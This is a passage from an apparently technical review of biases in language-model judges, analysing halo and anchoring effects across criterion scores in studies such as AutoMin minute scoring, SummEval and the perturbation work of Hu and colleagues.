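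They also calculated a ratio that allows for noise, much like the correction in the previous section. It compares scores on different questions in the benchmark, dividing their average correlation when the criteria differ by their average correlation when the criterion is the same. For example, if style scores on different questions correlate at 0.60 on average, correctness scores do too, and style on one question correlates with correctness on another at 0.57, the ratio is 0.57/0.60, or 0.95. By convention, a ratio above 0.85 means that two criteria are not clearly distinct.

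### How far the criteria explain the verdict

The overall verdict should follow from the criterion scores if the judge uses them as the prompt asks. Feuer and colleagues tested this with a regression:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ · correctness + b₂ · completeness + b₃ · safety + b₄ · conciseness + b₅ · style + error.

The regression finds the weights b that bring the predicted verdicts closest to the actual ones. R² is then the share of the variation in verdicts that the criterion scores explain. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a less simple way. It raised R² by only 0.02 to 0.04. These are the results of the second version:

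| Judge | R² | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without | 0.39–0.40 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without | 0.10–0.13 | 87–91% |

These figures are surprising given the collapse. If one overall impression set all five criterion scores and the verdict, the scores should predict the verdict almost perfectly, but DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores explain very little of it. The judge writes the verdict last, with all five criterion results in view, so seeing earlier scores evidently does not guarantee that a later one will follow them.

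Changing the weights from question to question, as the judge was instructed to do, would not explain a low R² if the five criteria correlate at 0.93 within individual judgements. Any weighted average of the five would then correlate at 0.93 or more with each of them, which puts R² at 0.86 or above. Either the low R² has another cause, or the correlations are lower in individual judgements than the factor analysis suggests.

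Faulty output is one possible explanation. DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores deviated from the required format in 8% to 40% of cases, depending on the run, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the format reliably on most criteria but failed to do so on safety in 33% of cases, often because it wrote that the criterion did not apply.

Averaging hides most of this, and R² for the benchmark's final rankings was 0.998. Feuer and colleagues attribute the high figure to the rating method, which they think conceals real uncertainty. The method resembles the Elo system in chess and turns many comparisons into one number per model. Averaging would also cancel random errors in single verdicts, so a high R² for the rankings is compatible with judges that are noisy but roughly right about which models are better.

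### What reasoning changed

Asking the judge to explain its decisions raised R² for both QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. However, both are reasoning models, so they may have reasoned before answering even when they were not asked to explain. Feuer and colleagues also ran the judges with and without requested reasoning on two sets of chatbots, but on one set they changed the baseline model as well. With requested reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B's rate of faulty scores fell from 17% to 8% on the set where the baseline stayed the same and rose from 21% to 40% on the set where it changed. Fewer faulty scores could therefore explain part of the rise in R², at least in some runs.

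A higher R² means that the verdict fits the criterion scores more closely. This would also happen if reasoning led the judge to pick a winner first and then favour that answer on every criterion, so a higher R² is not evidence of less halo.

### Why human scores are needed here

Feuer and colleagues had no human scores for the five criteria on these answers, so the correlations above 0.93 can't be compared with a human baseline. Some of the correlation probably reflects real differences between the chatbots. One set ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4, and even a perfect judge would prefer GPT-4 on almost every criterion. The definitions of the criteria also overlap. The prompt includes the remark that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and its definition of correctness includes following any instructions about style.

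Other criteria should conflict, such as completeness and conciseness, since a longer answer is often more complete but less concise. A correlation of 0.93 between these two would be hard to believe for chatbots of similar ability, but it is possible for a group whose abilities vary as widely as they do here. Correlations within a narrower group would help show whether the range of ability explains the high figure. Even those could not show whether a judge's style scores follow people's opinions of the style or of the facts.

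Feuer and colleagues ran some judges on correctness, conciseness or style alone. The chatbots' ratings changed dramatically, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Since the ranking largely held with only one criterion in the prompt, scoring several criteria in one answer is unlikely to be its only cause. The chatbots may really differ that consistently across criteria, or the judge's scores may reflect the same overall impression whichever criterion it is given.

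## The same minutes scored again with a chain-of-thought prompt

The AutoMin organisers wrote a chain-of-thought prompt for their 2025 contest, hoping for more reliable scores. Shinde and colleagues then had GPT-4 score the 2023 minutes again, once with the new prompt and once with the old AFGR prompt. Both prompts use joint scoring, and many of the minutes already had human scores, so the two runs can be compared on both the correlation between criteria and the agreement with humans. But the prompts differ in much more than whether they ask for reasoning.

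### Three sets of scores

The comparison uses three sets of GPT-4 scores:

- the 2023 scores from the AFGR prompt;
- scores from a 2025 version of GPT-4 with the same AFGR prompt;
- scores from the 2025 version with the chain-of-thought prompt.

The two sets of AFGR scores show what changed between 2023 and 2025 under the same prompt. The transcripts changed as well as the model, because the 2023 judge read them with the filler removed, and Shinde and colleagues mention no such cuts in 2025. Comparing the two sets from 2025 shows the effect of the new prompt.

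The AFGR prompt asks for scores from 0 to 10, and the chain-of-thought prompt asks for scores from 1 to 5. Shinde and colleagues converted the AFGR scores to the 1-to-5 scale with the formula y = 0.4x + 1. For the 2023 scores, they mistakenly added the 1 to the standard deviations too, so a standard deviation of 0.45 became 1.18 instead of 0.18, but this does not affect the correlations.

Only one team entered the minuting task in 2025, and the organisers had no money for new human scores, so they used the 2023 human scores for the English project meetings.

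### What happened to the correlations

The slides in which Shinde and colleagues presented their results give the correlation for every pair of criteria, with individual meetings as data points:

| Pair of criteria | 2023, AFGR | 2025, AFGR | 2025, chain-of-thought | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy and relevance | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Fluency and grammaticality | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
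| Adequacy and fluency | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Adequacy and grammaticality | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Relevance and fluency | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Relevance and grammaticality | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

(The 0.77 is an exception to the organisers' statement that every 2023 pair correlated above 0.8.)

Shinde and colleagues conclude that asking for all four scores at once caused problems in 2023 but "works better this year". They point to the grammaticality scores from the chain-of-thought prompt, which correlate at 0.86 with fluency but only at about 0.7 with adequacy and relevance. This makes sense because fluency and grammaticality both concern language. However, the AFGR prompt produced nearly the same correlations between grammaticality and the two content criteria in 2025 (0.71 and 0.75), so most of the improvement since 2023 came before the organisers changed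 the prompt.

With the same model, the chain-of-thought prompt clearly changed only the correlation between fluency and grammaticality, which fell from 0.97 to 0.86. No other pair's correlation moved by more than 0.06. If judgements of content influenced the language scores, this halo effect would appear in the last four rows, which hardly changed.

The adequacy and relevance scores remained almost identical to each other under both prompts. Shinde and colleagues are not very surprised, because the two words are near synonyms in ordinary use and good coverage may really go together with well-chosen content.

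### Weak programs in the 2025 figures

The 2023 correlations come from seven programs, but the 2025 ones appear to come from fourteen. Four of the additions are versions of the new team's program, built on older, smaller summarisation models. Their minutes averaged between 36 and 78 words, compared with 388 for GPT-4's new minutes. With the chain-of-thought prompt, they averaged between 1.00 and 1.08 for adequacy, almost the lowest possible score, and also scored poorly for fluency. Including such weak programs raises the 2025 correlations.

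The averages for the seven programs scored in all three conditions give a fairer comparison with 2023. Their adequacy and fluency scores correlate at 0.95 in 2023, 0.92 with the AFGR prompt in 2025 and 0.88 with the chain-of-thought prompt. For adequacy and grammaticality, the correlations are 0.88, 0.91 and 0.87, in the same order. Seven programs are too few for such small differences to mean much.

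The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the correlation within a single program's minutes. Covariance is a correlation before division by the two standard deviations, and it splits into two parts:

total covariance = covariance between programs + covariance within programs.

The programs' averages give the part between programs, and the overall correlation and standard deviations give the total. Subtraction leaves the part within programs. For adequacy and fluency, gaps between programs account for about 97% of the total with the AFGR prompt and about 90% with the chain-of-thought prompt. Converting the remainder back into correlations gives these estimates for 2025:

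| Pair of criteria, within programs | AFGR | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency and grammaticality | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Adequacy and fluency | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Adequacy and grammaticality | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Relevance and fluency | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Relevance and grammaticality | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Rounding in the published figures could shift each estimate by about 0.05, and the method assumes that the correlations cover all fourteen programs and twelve meetings. Even so, the estimates don't suggest that the chain-of-thought prompt separated content from language, since three of the four correlations between the two went up.

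A rise in these correlations could come from a stronger halo effect, from less noise in the scores, or from a judge that detected more of the real differences between one program's better and worse minutes. The prompt seems to have helped the model distinguish fluency from grammaticality, but the definitions of both criteria also changed.

### Agreement with the human scores

The new prompt did not bring the scores closer to the human ones. These are the Pearson correlations between automatic and human scores on the same criterion, again with individual meetings as data points. ROUGE-1 produces one score for each set of minutes, so in its row the same score is compared with each of the four human scores.

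| Automatic score | Adequacy | Fluency | Grammaticality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, AFGR | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 2025, AFGR | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 2025, chain-of-thought | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The new prompt lowered agreement on the content criteria, from 0.28 to 0.17 for adequacy and from 0.29 to 0.13 for relevance. Agreement on the two language criteria hardly changed. The organisers had reason to expect the opposite, because the new prompt has the model check the minutes against the transcript, which should help most with content.

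These figures rest on at most 72 sets of minutes, from eight programs and nine meetings. If the 72 sets were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.17 would run from about −0.06 to 0.39. Because both prompts were used on the same minutes, chance should affect the difference between the two correlations less than it affects either one alone. But minutes from the same program or meeting tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than 72 independent sets would provide.

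Noisy human scores limit how high any of these correlations can go, but they don't fully explain the poor results, because another metric correlated better with the human scores on the same minutes. BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the minutes given a reference version, correlated at 0.51 with human adequacy and 0.52 with human relevance.

GPT-4 and the human judges ranked some programs differently. In the human scores that Ghosal and colleagues collected, Zoom-long and Team Iterate both beat davinci-003 on adequacy. With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 gave davinci-003 an average of 3.08, against 2.42 for Zoom-long and 2.08 for Team Iterate. Under both prompts in 2025, the four sets of minutes written by OpenAI models took the top four places for adequacy. If GPT-4's preference for text like its own caused this ranking, asking for evidence from the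 transcript evidently did not remove that preference.

The Campbell and Fiske test gives mixed results. With the AFGR prompt in 2025, the judge's adequacy scores correlated at 0.28 with human adequacy and 0.09 with human fluency. Its fluency scores correlated at 0.28 with human fluency and 0.18 with human adequacy. Each score therefore correlated more strongly with the human score for the same criterion than with the other, which was barely the case in 2023.

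The chain-of-thought prompt still separated adequacy from fluency, but adequacy scores had a smaller advantage over fluency scores in their correlation with human adequacy ratings (0.17 against 0.11). Relevance scores correlated with human relevance ratings at only 0.13, half as strongly as the same prompt's grammaticality scores did (0.26).

Shinde and colleagues conclude that the new prompt did not usefully improve agreement with humans, and these figures support that. In their slides, they go further and say they "cannot really recommend" judge models. That advice fits these prompts and these minutes, but it rests on far too few human scores to apply to judge models in general.

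### Minutes attached to the wrong meeting

The organisers also got a different kind of test by accident, when they noticed that some of GPT-4's 2023 minutes of European Parliament sessions had been paired with the wrong transcript. They checked 91 sessions by hand and found that 45 had minutes from another session.

Unlike a table of correlations, scoring minutes of the wrong meeting is a test with a known right answer. The minutes should score very badly on adequacy and relevance, but their fluency and grammaticality scores should stay about the same because the language hasn't changed. If those two scores also fall, judgements of content are probably affecting judgements of language.

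Shinde and colleagues compared the scores of the 45 mismatched sets with those of correctly matched GPT-4 minutes, using the 2025 model:

| Criterion | AFGR: matched | AFGR: mismatched | Chain-of-thought: matched | Chain-of-thought: mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 4.22 | 1.43 | 4.61 | 1.20 |
| Relevance | 4.19 | 1.37 | 4.68 | 1.24 |
| Fluency | 4.64 | 3.99 | 4.93 | 4.64 |
| Grammaticality | 4.95 | 4.72 | 4.98 | 4.82 |

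The model caught the mismatches with both prompts. With the AFGR prompt, content scores fell by about 2.8 points and fluency by 0.65. With the chain-of-thought prompt, content scores fell by about 3.4 points and fluency by 0.29. The fall in fluency was therefore about 23% of the fall in content with the AFGR prompt and 8% with the chain-of-thought prompt. This is the best evidence in the study that the chain-of-thought prompt made the scores more independent.

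Shinde and colleagues give a different reason for the same conclusion. They note that grammaticality scores from the chain-of-thought prompt rightly failed to identify the mismatched minutes. But so did those from the AFGR prompt. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.41 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 0.26 with the AFGR prompt), so grammaticality does not favour either prompt.

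They also consider the chain-of-thought prompt a little more robust because it produced a larger gap in content scores. Much of that advantage disappears when the gap is measured in standard deviations. For relevance, the gap is about five standard deviations with either prompt. For adequacy, it is 5.6 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 5.0 with the AFGR prompt. With both prompts, the gap is more than large enough to spot the wrong minutes.

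The two groups of minutes also differ in when they were written. All 45 mismatched sets date from 2023, while the matched group includes minutes that GPT-4 wrote in 2025. Across the parliamentary sessions, GPT-4's minutes averaged 78 words in 2023 and 198 in 2025. If the newer minutes also read better, some of the fall in fluency scores reflects a real difference, and the spill is smaller than it looks. This would affect the results for both prompts, since both were used to score the same minutes, so it can't easily explain why the fall is larger with one prompt than with the other.

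The different scales might explain some of that. One step on the AFGR scale is worth 0.4 of a point after conversion, so the judge can lower a fluency score slightly. On the five-point scale, the next score below a 5 is a 4, so if the effect on the judge is slight, it may still give a 5. The spread of the scores is consistent with this. With the chain-of-thought prompt, fluency scores for the mismatched minutes had a standard deviation of 0.91, which could not have exceeded 0.5 if every set had received a 4 or a 5. Some sets must therefore have scored 3 or lower, and most of the others must have kept a 5 for the average to stay at 4.64.

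### A conflict with the full results

The averages for the whole parliamentary test set show the opposite. They compare all of GPT-4's 2023 minutes with all of its 2025 minutes, which the same judge scored with the same two prompts.

| Comparison | Prompt | Fall in content scores | Fall in fluency | Fluency as a share of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 checked sessions | AFGR | 2.81 | 0.65 | 23% |
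| 91 checked sessions | Chain-of-thought | 3.43 | 0.29 | 8% |
| Whole test set | AFGR | 2.82 | 0.69 | 24% |
| Whole test set | Chain-of-thought | 3.20 | 1.05 | 33% |

The AFGR results are almost the same in both comparisons. With the chain-of-thought prompt, however, fluency falls by 1.05 points in the whole test set. This drop is more than three times as large as the one in the checked sessions, and it is also larger than the drop with the AFGR prompt.

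The seriousness of this conflict depends on why the 2023 minutes scored so badly across the whole test set. Shinde and colleagues blame their brevity, since GPT-4 wrote only about five bullet points per session in 2023. Mismatches would explain the scores at least as well. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the 2023 minutes averaged 1.58 for adequacy, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If nine sets in ten were mismatched, and matched and mismatched minutes scored as they did in the checked sessions, the average would be about 1.5 and the standard deviation about 1.2. But the organisers found a much lower rate of mismatches in the 91 sessions they checked, so this explanation remains a guess.

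If that explanation is right, the whole test set is a larger version of the same accidental test, with the opposite result. If brevity is the cause, something about these minutes still lowered the fluency score by a full point under the new prompt, while grammaticality fell by only 0.28. Either way, the 8% figure is too fragile to show that the chain-of-thought prompt reduces spill. A table of scores for each session, with the mismatched ones marked, would settle the question.

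### What else changed in the prompt

Even a clear difference between the two prompts would not show what reasoning does, because several other things changed as well.

The most important difference between the two prompts is in their definitions. The AFGR prompt closely follows the instructions that the human annotators received, while the chain-of-thought prompt uses general definitions from earlier literature. It defines adequacy as the amount of meaning expressed compared with a reference sample, although the judge receives no reference minutes. It defines relevance as "how closely are the documents related", which includes no penalty for reporting small talk.

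This could account for the lower agreement on content. A judge that follows the new definitions is no longer scoring what the annotators scored, however well it reasons. The new wording also gives the model less help in telling adequacy from relevance, since both definitions now come close to measuring how much the minutes resemble something else.

The reasoning steps in the prompt are also a poor fit for judging adequacy. Listing the points in the minutes and finding evidence for them can expose invented content, but not omissions. In the booking-system example, the model would find support for the test results, the loading times, the translation and the meeting room. The postponed launch would not be on the list, because the minutes don't mention it. To catch the omission, the model would have to start from the transcript and look for its main points in the minutes.

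The prompt then tells the model to recheck its lowest score and confirm that the definitions don't allow a higher one. If the scores for the booking-system minutes are 2, 5, 5 and 4, this self-check can raise the 2 to a 3 but can't lower a 5 that is too generous. It therefore pushes the four scores closer together, even though the prompt is meant to keep the criteria separate. Shinde and colleagues hoped it would reduce random variation.

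### Did the model reason before scoring?

A more basic doubt is whether the model wrote out any reasoning before it gave scores. The prompt requires a record that puts the scores before the justifications and has no field for the list of points and evidence. Shinde and colleagues report that every answer followed this format.

Software that enforces a format also tends to fix the order of writing. *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's documentation as saying that structured outputs follow the order of the fields in the requested format. The organisers' slides mention "function calls", a related way of making a model fill in set fields. The model therefore most likely wrote its scores before justifying them. It also could not have done the self-check in its answer, because it had already written the scores.

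The judge was probably an ordinary version of GPT-4 that gave its scores without writing any analysis first, rather than a model with hidden reasoning, which could have done all this work before starting the record. The organisers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0 and a related setting, top-p, to 1. Microsoft lists both among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support.

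If so, the comparison is between two score-first prompts with different definitions and scales. The longer instructions may still have influenced the scores, since the model processes the whole prompt before writing anything. But neither the disappointing agreement with humans nor the smaller fall in fluency scores for the mismatched minutes would then be evidence about whether reasoning before scoring helps.

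The organisers could run a fair test of reasoning with only small changes to their prompt. They could restore the annotators' definitions, add a field for the points and evidence, and run the prompt twice on the same minutes, once with that field and the justifications before the scores and once with both after the scores.

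## Experiments that change the order, the visible scores or one quality of the text

Because a table of correlations can't distinguish anchoring from an overall impression, some researchers have changed the order of the criteria or shown the judge an earlier score. Others have worsened one quality of a text and left the others unchanged.

### GPT-4's correlation of 0.979

Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score SummEval's news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one answer, in that order. Consistency means factual agreement with the article, so a well-organised summary can still score badly on it. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. Stureborg and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring.

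The 0.979 is a Pearson correlation, and the paper describes no adjustment for differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. Pooling good and bad systems may have raised it, but the human scores cover the same systems, so pooling could have raised their correlation too. In the model used earlier, with a true correlation of 0.3 and no noise, differences between systems would need 32 times the variance of the other differences in quality to produce 0.979 by themselves. An overall impression would need the same variance. A judge that only anchored would have to move its consistency score about 81% of the way towards its coherence score.

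Such a high correlation makes the two scores almost interchangeable. GPT-4 gave whole numbers from 1 to 10. If its scores on each criterion had a standard deviation of 2 points, the coherence score minus the consistency score must have been the same number for at least roughly four in five summaries.

The human correlation probably understates how closely the two qualities are related, because the human raters gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, while GPT-4 often gave low scores. Suppose the raters gave 90% of the summaries the top mark and the rest a single lower mark, and that their underlying judgements follow bell curves. An underlying correlation of 0.54 would then appear as 0.315. The same crowding at the top of the scale would reduce 0.979 only to 0.57, so it can't explain the whole difference.

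GPT-4's inconsistency makes the 0.979 correlation look more suspicious. When it scored the same summaries repeatedly, its scores on the same criterion had an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.587. If each score's random error were independent, two different criteria could not correlate more closely than two runs of the same criterion. The scores within one answer therefore seem to share errors, which could happen if the model anchored on the first score or if its impression of a summary changed from run to run. The comparison is rough, because alpha is not a correlation and GPT-4 would vary much less at temperature 0.

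### Moving coherence down the order

In a second experiment, Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the four criteria in one answer and varied the position of coherence. Kendall's tau between the model's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth.

The fall in agreement when other scores come first supports anchoring, because an overall impression of the summary should affect the coherence score equally in every position. But the fall is small, and agreement rises slightly between third and fourth place. If the test used all 1,600 summaries and they were independent, each tau would have a standard error of about 0.02. If the same summaries appeared in every position, the comparison between positions is somewhat more precise than that standard error suggests.

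The order test doesn't separate anchoring from a shared impression. It measured agreement with experts, not whether the coherence score moved towards the score before it. Writing a low consistency score might change the model's impression of the whole summary, which would then affect every later score. Agreement might also have fallen because later scores are noisier. Even if anchoring caused the entire fall, a shared impression could still produce most of the correlation between criteria.

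A small fall in agreement with the experts also doesn't rule out strong anchoring. If the judge's consistency and relevance scores predict the experts' coherence scores nearly as well as its own coherence scores do, the judge could copy them when scoring coherence and agreement would fall only slightly.

A more direct test would keep the summary fixed, write a false coherence score at the start of the model's answer, and let the model go on to score consistency. If a false 2 led to lower consistency scores than a false 9, the visible number would have to be the cause.

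Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, varied the order of the criteria for six newer open-weight models. The models scored SummEval summaries on four criteria and short stories from the HANNA collection on six. Each criterion appeared equally often in each position, and changing the order significantly shifted the scores.

However, position can affect a score even when no other scores come before it. Xu and colleagues also gave the models one criterion at a time, with a list of descriptions for the scores 1 to 5, and rotated the list. A judge unaffected by position would choose each position in the list 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time. A shift in scores after reordering the criteria could therefore come from a preference for certain positions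 in the prompt.

Stureborg and colleagues advise evaluators to score only one criterion per answer. They built a new judge that follows this and other advice, and it beat two earlier methods on one set of news summaries. But that test had only one criterion to score, so it provides no evidence on whether scoring criteria separately helps.

### Showing the judge an earlier score

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, changed a visible score directly. They wrote 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, and used GPT-5.2 to produce one fairly good answer to each. Eight judge models then scored these fixed answers from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

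- no information about earlier attempts;
- a note that the answer was a revision;
- the same note with an attempt number and a prior score.

The researchers drew the prior score at random from 0 to just under 4, the threshold for accepting an answer. The score therefore contained no information about the answer's quality, but the judges were not told this. This table compares the third condition with the first.

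| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
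| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores. DeepSeek-R1 was one of them, although it reasons before it answers.

The prior score was for an earlier attempt at the same task, not for another criterion. A judge might reasonably expect a revision of a poor draft to keep some of its faults, but a low adequacy score is weak evidence of poor grammar. In joint scoring, the judge also writes the earlier scores itself. The experiment therefore shows that a score in the prompt can affect a judgement, but it does not measure how much adequacy scores influence fluency scores.

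It's also unclear how much of the change comes from the prior score itself. The third condition adds an attempt number and changes the note's layout, and no condition replaced the prior score with an irrelevant number. For one story, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score. Changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference to the probabilities of GPT-4.1's next score. That looks more like a reaction to being told that an earlier draft had failed than a shift towards a particular number.

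Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on GPT-4.1, using a single summarisation task. One was a chain-of-thought prompt that told the model to analyse each criterion separately before scoring, and the other warned it to disregard prior scores and revision notes.

| Prompt | No note | With prior score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
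| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither reduced the fall. The chain-of-thought prompt made it larger, but mainly by raising the scores that GPT-4.1 gave without a note. With a prior score in view, the original and chain-of-thought prompts produced almost the same average. But the judge followed the prior score more closely with the chain-of-thought prompt, where each extra point in the prior score raised the judge's score by 0.51, compared with 0.27 with the original.

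This experiment may not have tested reasoning before scoring, because the required output lists the score first and the rationale later, as does the AutoMin organisers' chain-of-thought prompt. If GPT-4.1 followed that order, it wrote most of its analysis of the criteria after the score. The instruction also added an average of only 51 tokens to the response, which is very little for a separate analysis of each criterion.

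The warning worked better on a classification task. GPT-4.1 checked 219 messages from a company's compliance system, all of which an earlier model had classified correctly. Adding a false earlier label to the prompt reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the false label. With the chain-of-thought instruction, the false label reduced accuracy from 68.0% to 62.6%.

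### Damaging one quality of a text

To detect a halo effect more directly, a researcher can damage one quality of a text and see whether scores for the others fall. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses the term "distracted evaluation" for a judge whose rating changes when it shouldn't:

R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p).

Here R is the judge's rating of a response y to a prompt x on criterion p, and y_f is the same response after a change irrelevant to p.

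For *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 good texts, including summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables, and made 18 altered versions of each. Some versions contained spelling mistakes or wrong verb forms. Others had sentences in the wrong order, missing information, invented details or facts that contradicted the source. GPT-3.5 scored every version from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, and GPT-4 scored a fifth of the material. The researchers also tested Prometheus, a smaller model trained as a judge, for comparison.

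One original summary reports that Josh wants a tablet and that his friend Brian prefers other brands to Apple. In the version with conflicting facts, Brian recommends Apple and tells Josh to avoid Samsung. The new sentence is wrong but perfectly grammatical, so only the content scores should fall. These are the average falls in GPT-3.5's scores, where non-contradiction means that nothing in the text conflicts with the source:

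| Change to the text | Non-contradiction | Adequacy | Fluency | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting facts | 3.68 | 3.18 | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| Wrong names or things | 2.91 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.22 | 0.76 | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Wrong verb forms | 0.97 | 0.60 | 2.43 | 2.97 |
| A deleted sentence | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The conflicting facts lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points out of a possible 4, which is 76% as much as they lowered the non-contradiction score. Spelling mistakes lowered the non-contradiction score only a third as much as they lowered the grammaticality score. GPT-3.5 was therefore better at ignoring bad grammar when judging content than at ignoring false content when judging grammar.

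Each prompt asked for only one criterion, so earlier scores can't have caused this spillover. When the judge marked down the grammar, it had no score for non-contradiction to draw on.

The prompts also asked for a short analysis before each rating. In an earlier trial on SummEval, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's analyses of one criterion included remarks about others. Writing the analysis first may therefore have made the general impression affect the score, but the main experiment had no version without analysis for comparison.

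GPT-3.5 also lowered its scores too little for some errors. Deleting a sentence should lower informativeness, which covers how much of the required content is present, but that score fell by only 0.11. Putting sentences in the wrong order lowered coherence by only 0.15. A judge this insensitive to omissions would have trouble noticing that meeting minutes leave out the main decision.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the intended damage but worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged, especially after errors of grammar or fact. Prometheus did worst on both. In the trial on SummEval, GPT-4's scores also correlated more closely with human scores than GPT-3.5's did (0.63 on average against 0.52), but its confusion between criteria seemed more severe.

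Hu and colleagues also checked their alterations with 40 human annotators, whose judgements matched the expected effects 94% of the time when they had detailed definitions. But the annotators had an easier task than the judge models, because they saw the original and altered texts side by side and could easily notice that only a fact had changed. The models saw one text at a time. People working that way might also mark down the language of a false summary. The human check was small, with one original text from each of four datasets.

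In the accidental AutoMin test, GPT-4 scored minutes attached to the wrong meeting, and its fluency score fell by less than a quarter as much as its content scores. When a text contained conflicting facts, GPT-3.5's fluency score fell by 88% as much as its adequacy score. GPT-4 may be better at separating fluency from content, but the two tests also differed in their texts, prompts and type of damage.

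### Fuller definitions and other remedies

Vague definitions are an obvious possible cause, so Hu and colleagues wrote five versions of each criterion, from a bare name to a detailed definition that described every score. All five gave very similar results. Fuller definitions did make scores fall more clearly when they were supposed to, and made the scores for different criteria less alike. But the falls in scores that should not have fallen changed erratically, with no clear improvement.

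Human annotators benefited much more from the definitions. Their judgements matched the expected effects 77% of the time when they saw only a criterion's name and 94% when they saw a detailed definition. GPT-3.5 seems to have relied mostly on what it already associated with each name, although definitions did help with less familiar terms, such as "non-hallucination".

The spill remained even when the prompt named no criterion. Hu and colleagues infer that the models have a default way of evaluating text that penalises bad grammar and contradictions whatever they are asked to judge. Stureborg and colleagues found compatible evidence when they removed the source article from GPT-3.5's prompt. A judge needs the article to properly assess relevance, which is whether a summary picks out the article's important content. But the model's relevance scores still correlated with the experts' scores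 (tau of 0.18, compared with 0.33 when the article was included).

Hu and colleagues tried several further remedies:

- telling the judge to use only the stated criterion;
- making it list the relevant faults and their severity before scoring;
- having it check whether its first evaluation kept to the criterion, then revise it;
- including the definitions of the other criteria.

Each helped to some degree, but none had a generally significant effect. The second and third are forms of chain-of-thought prompting meant to reduce the halo effect, so their weak results make it less likely that a more careful procedure will remove it. However, the models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

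### A good word about something else

Malberg and colleagues tested language models for a halo effect. In each test, a model acts as a manager and rates one attribute of something on a seven-point scale. It then rates the same attribute again in a fresh prompt that also praises or criticises a separate attribute. A halo effect raises the second rating after praise and lowers it after criticism.

All 20 models shifted that way on average. The mean effect was 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no halo effect, and individual models ranged from 0.14 to 0.53. In the most common form of the study's measure, a rise from 4 to 6 counts as 0.33. The effect appeared even though the models could reason freely before choosing a rating. They rated only one attribute per prompt, so anchoring on earlier scores again cannot explain the effect.

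These managerial tests are weaker evidence of a mistake than the tests with damaged texts. A manager who knows little about a supplier's reliability might sensibly give some weight to its good customer service, even if the test's designers intended the two to be independent. But a judge scoring grammar can read the whole text, so it doesn't need to guess from the text's factual accuracy. The managerial tests show how readily models generalise from one attribute to another, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over to scores for summaries or minutes.

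### Tests on newer judges

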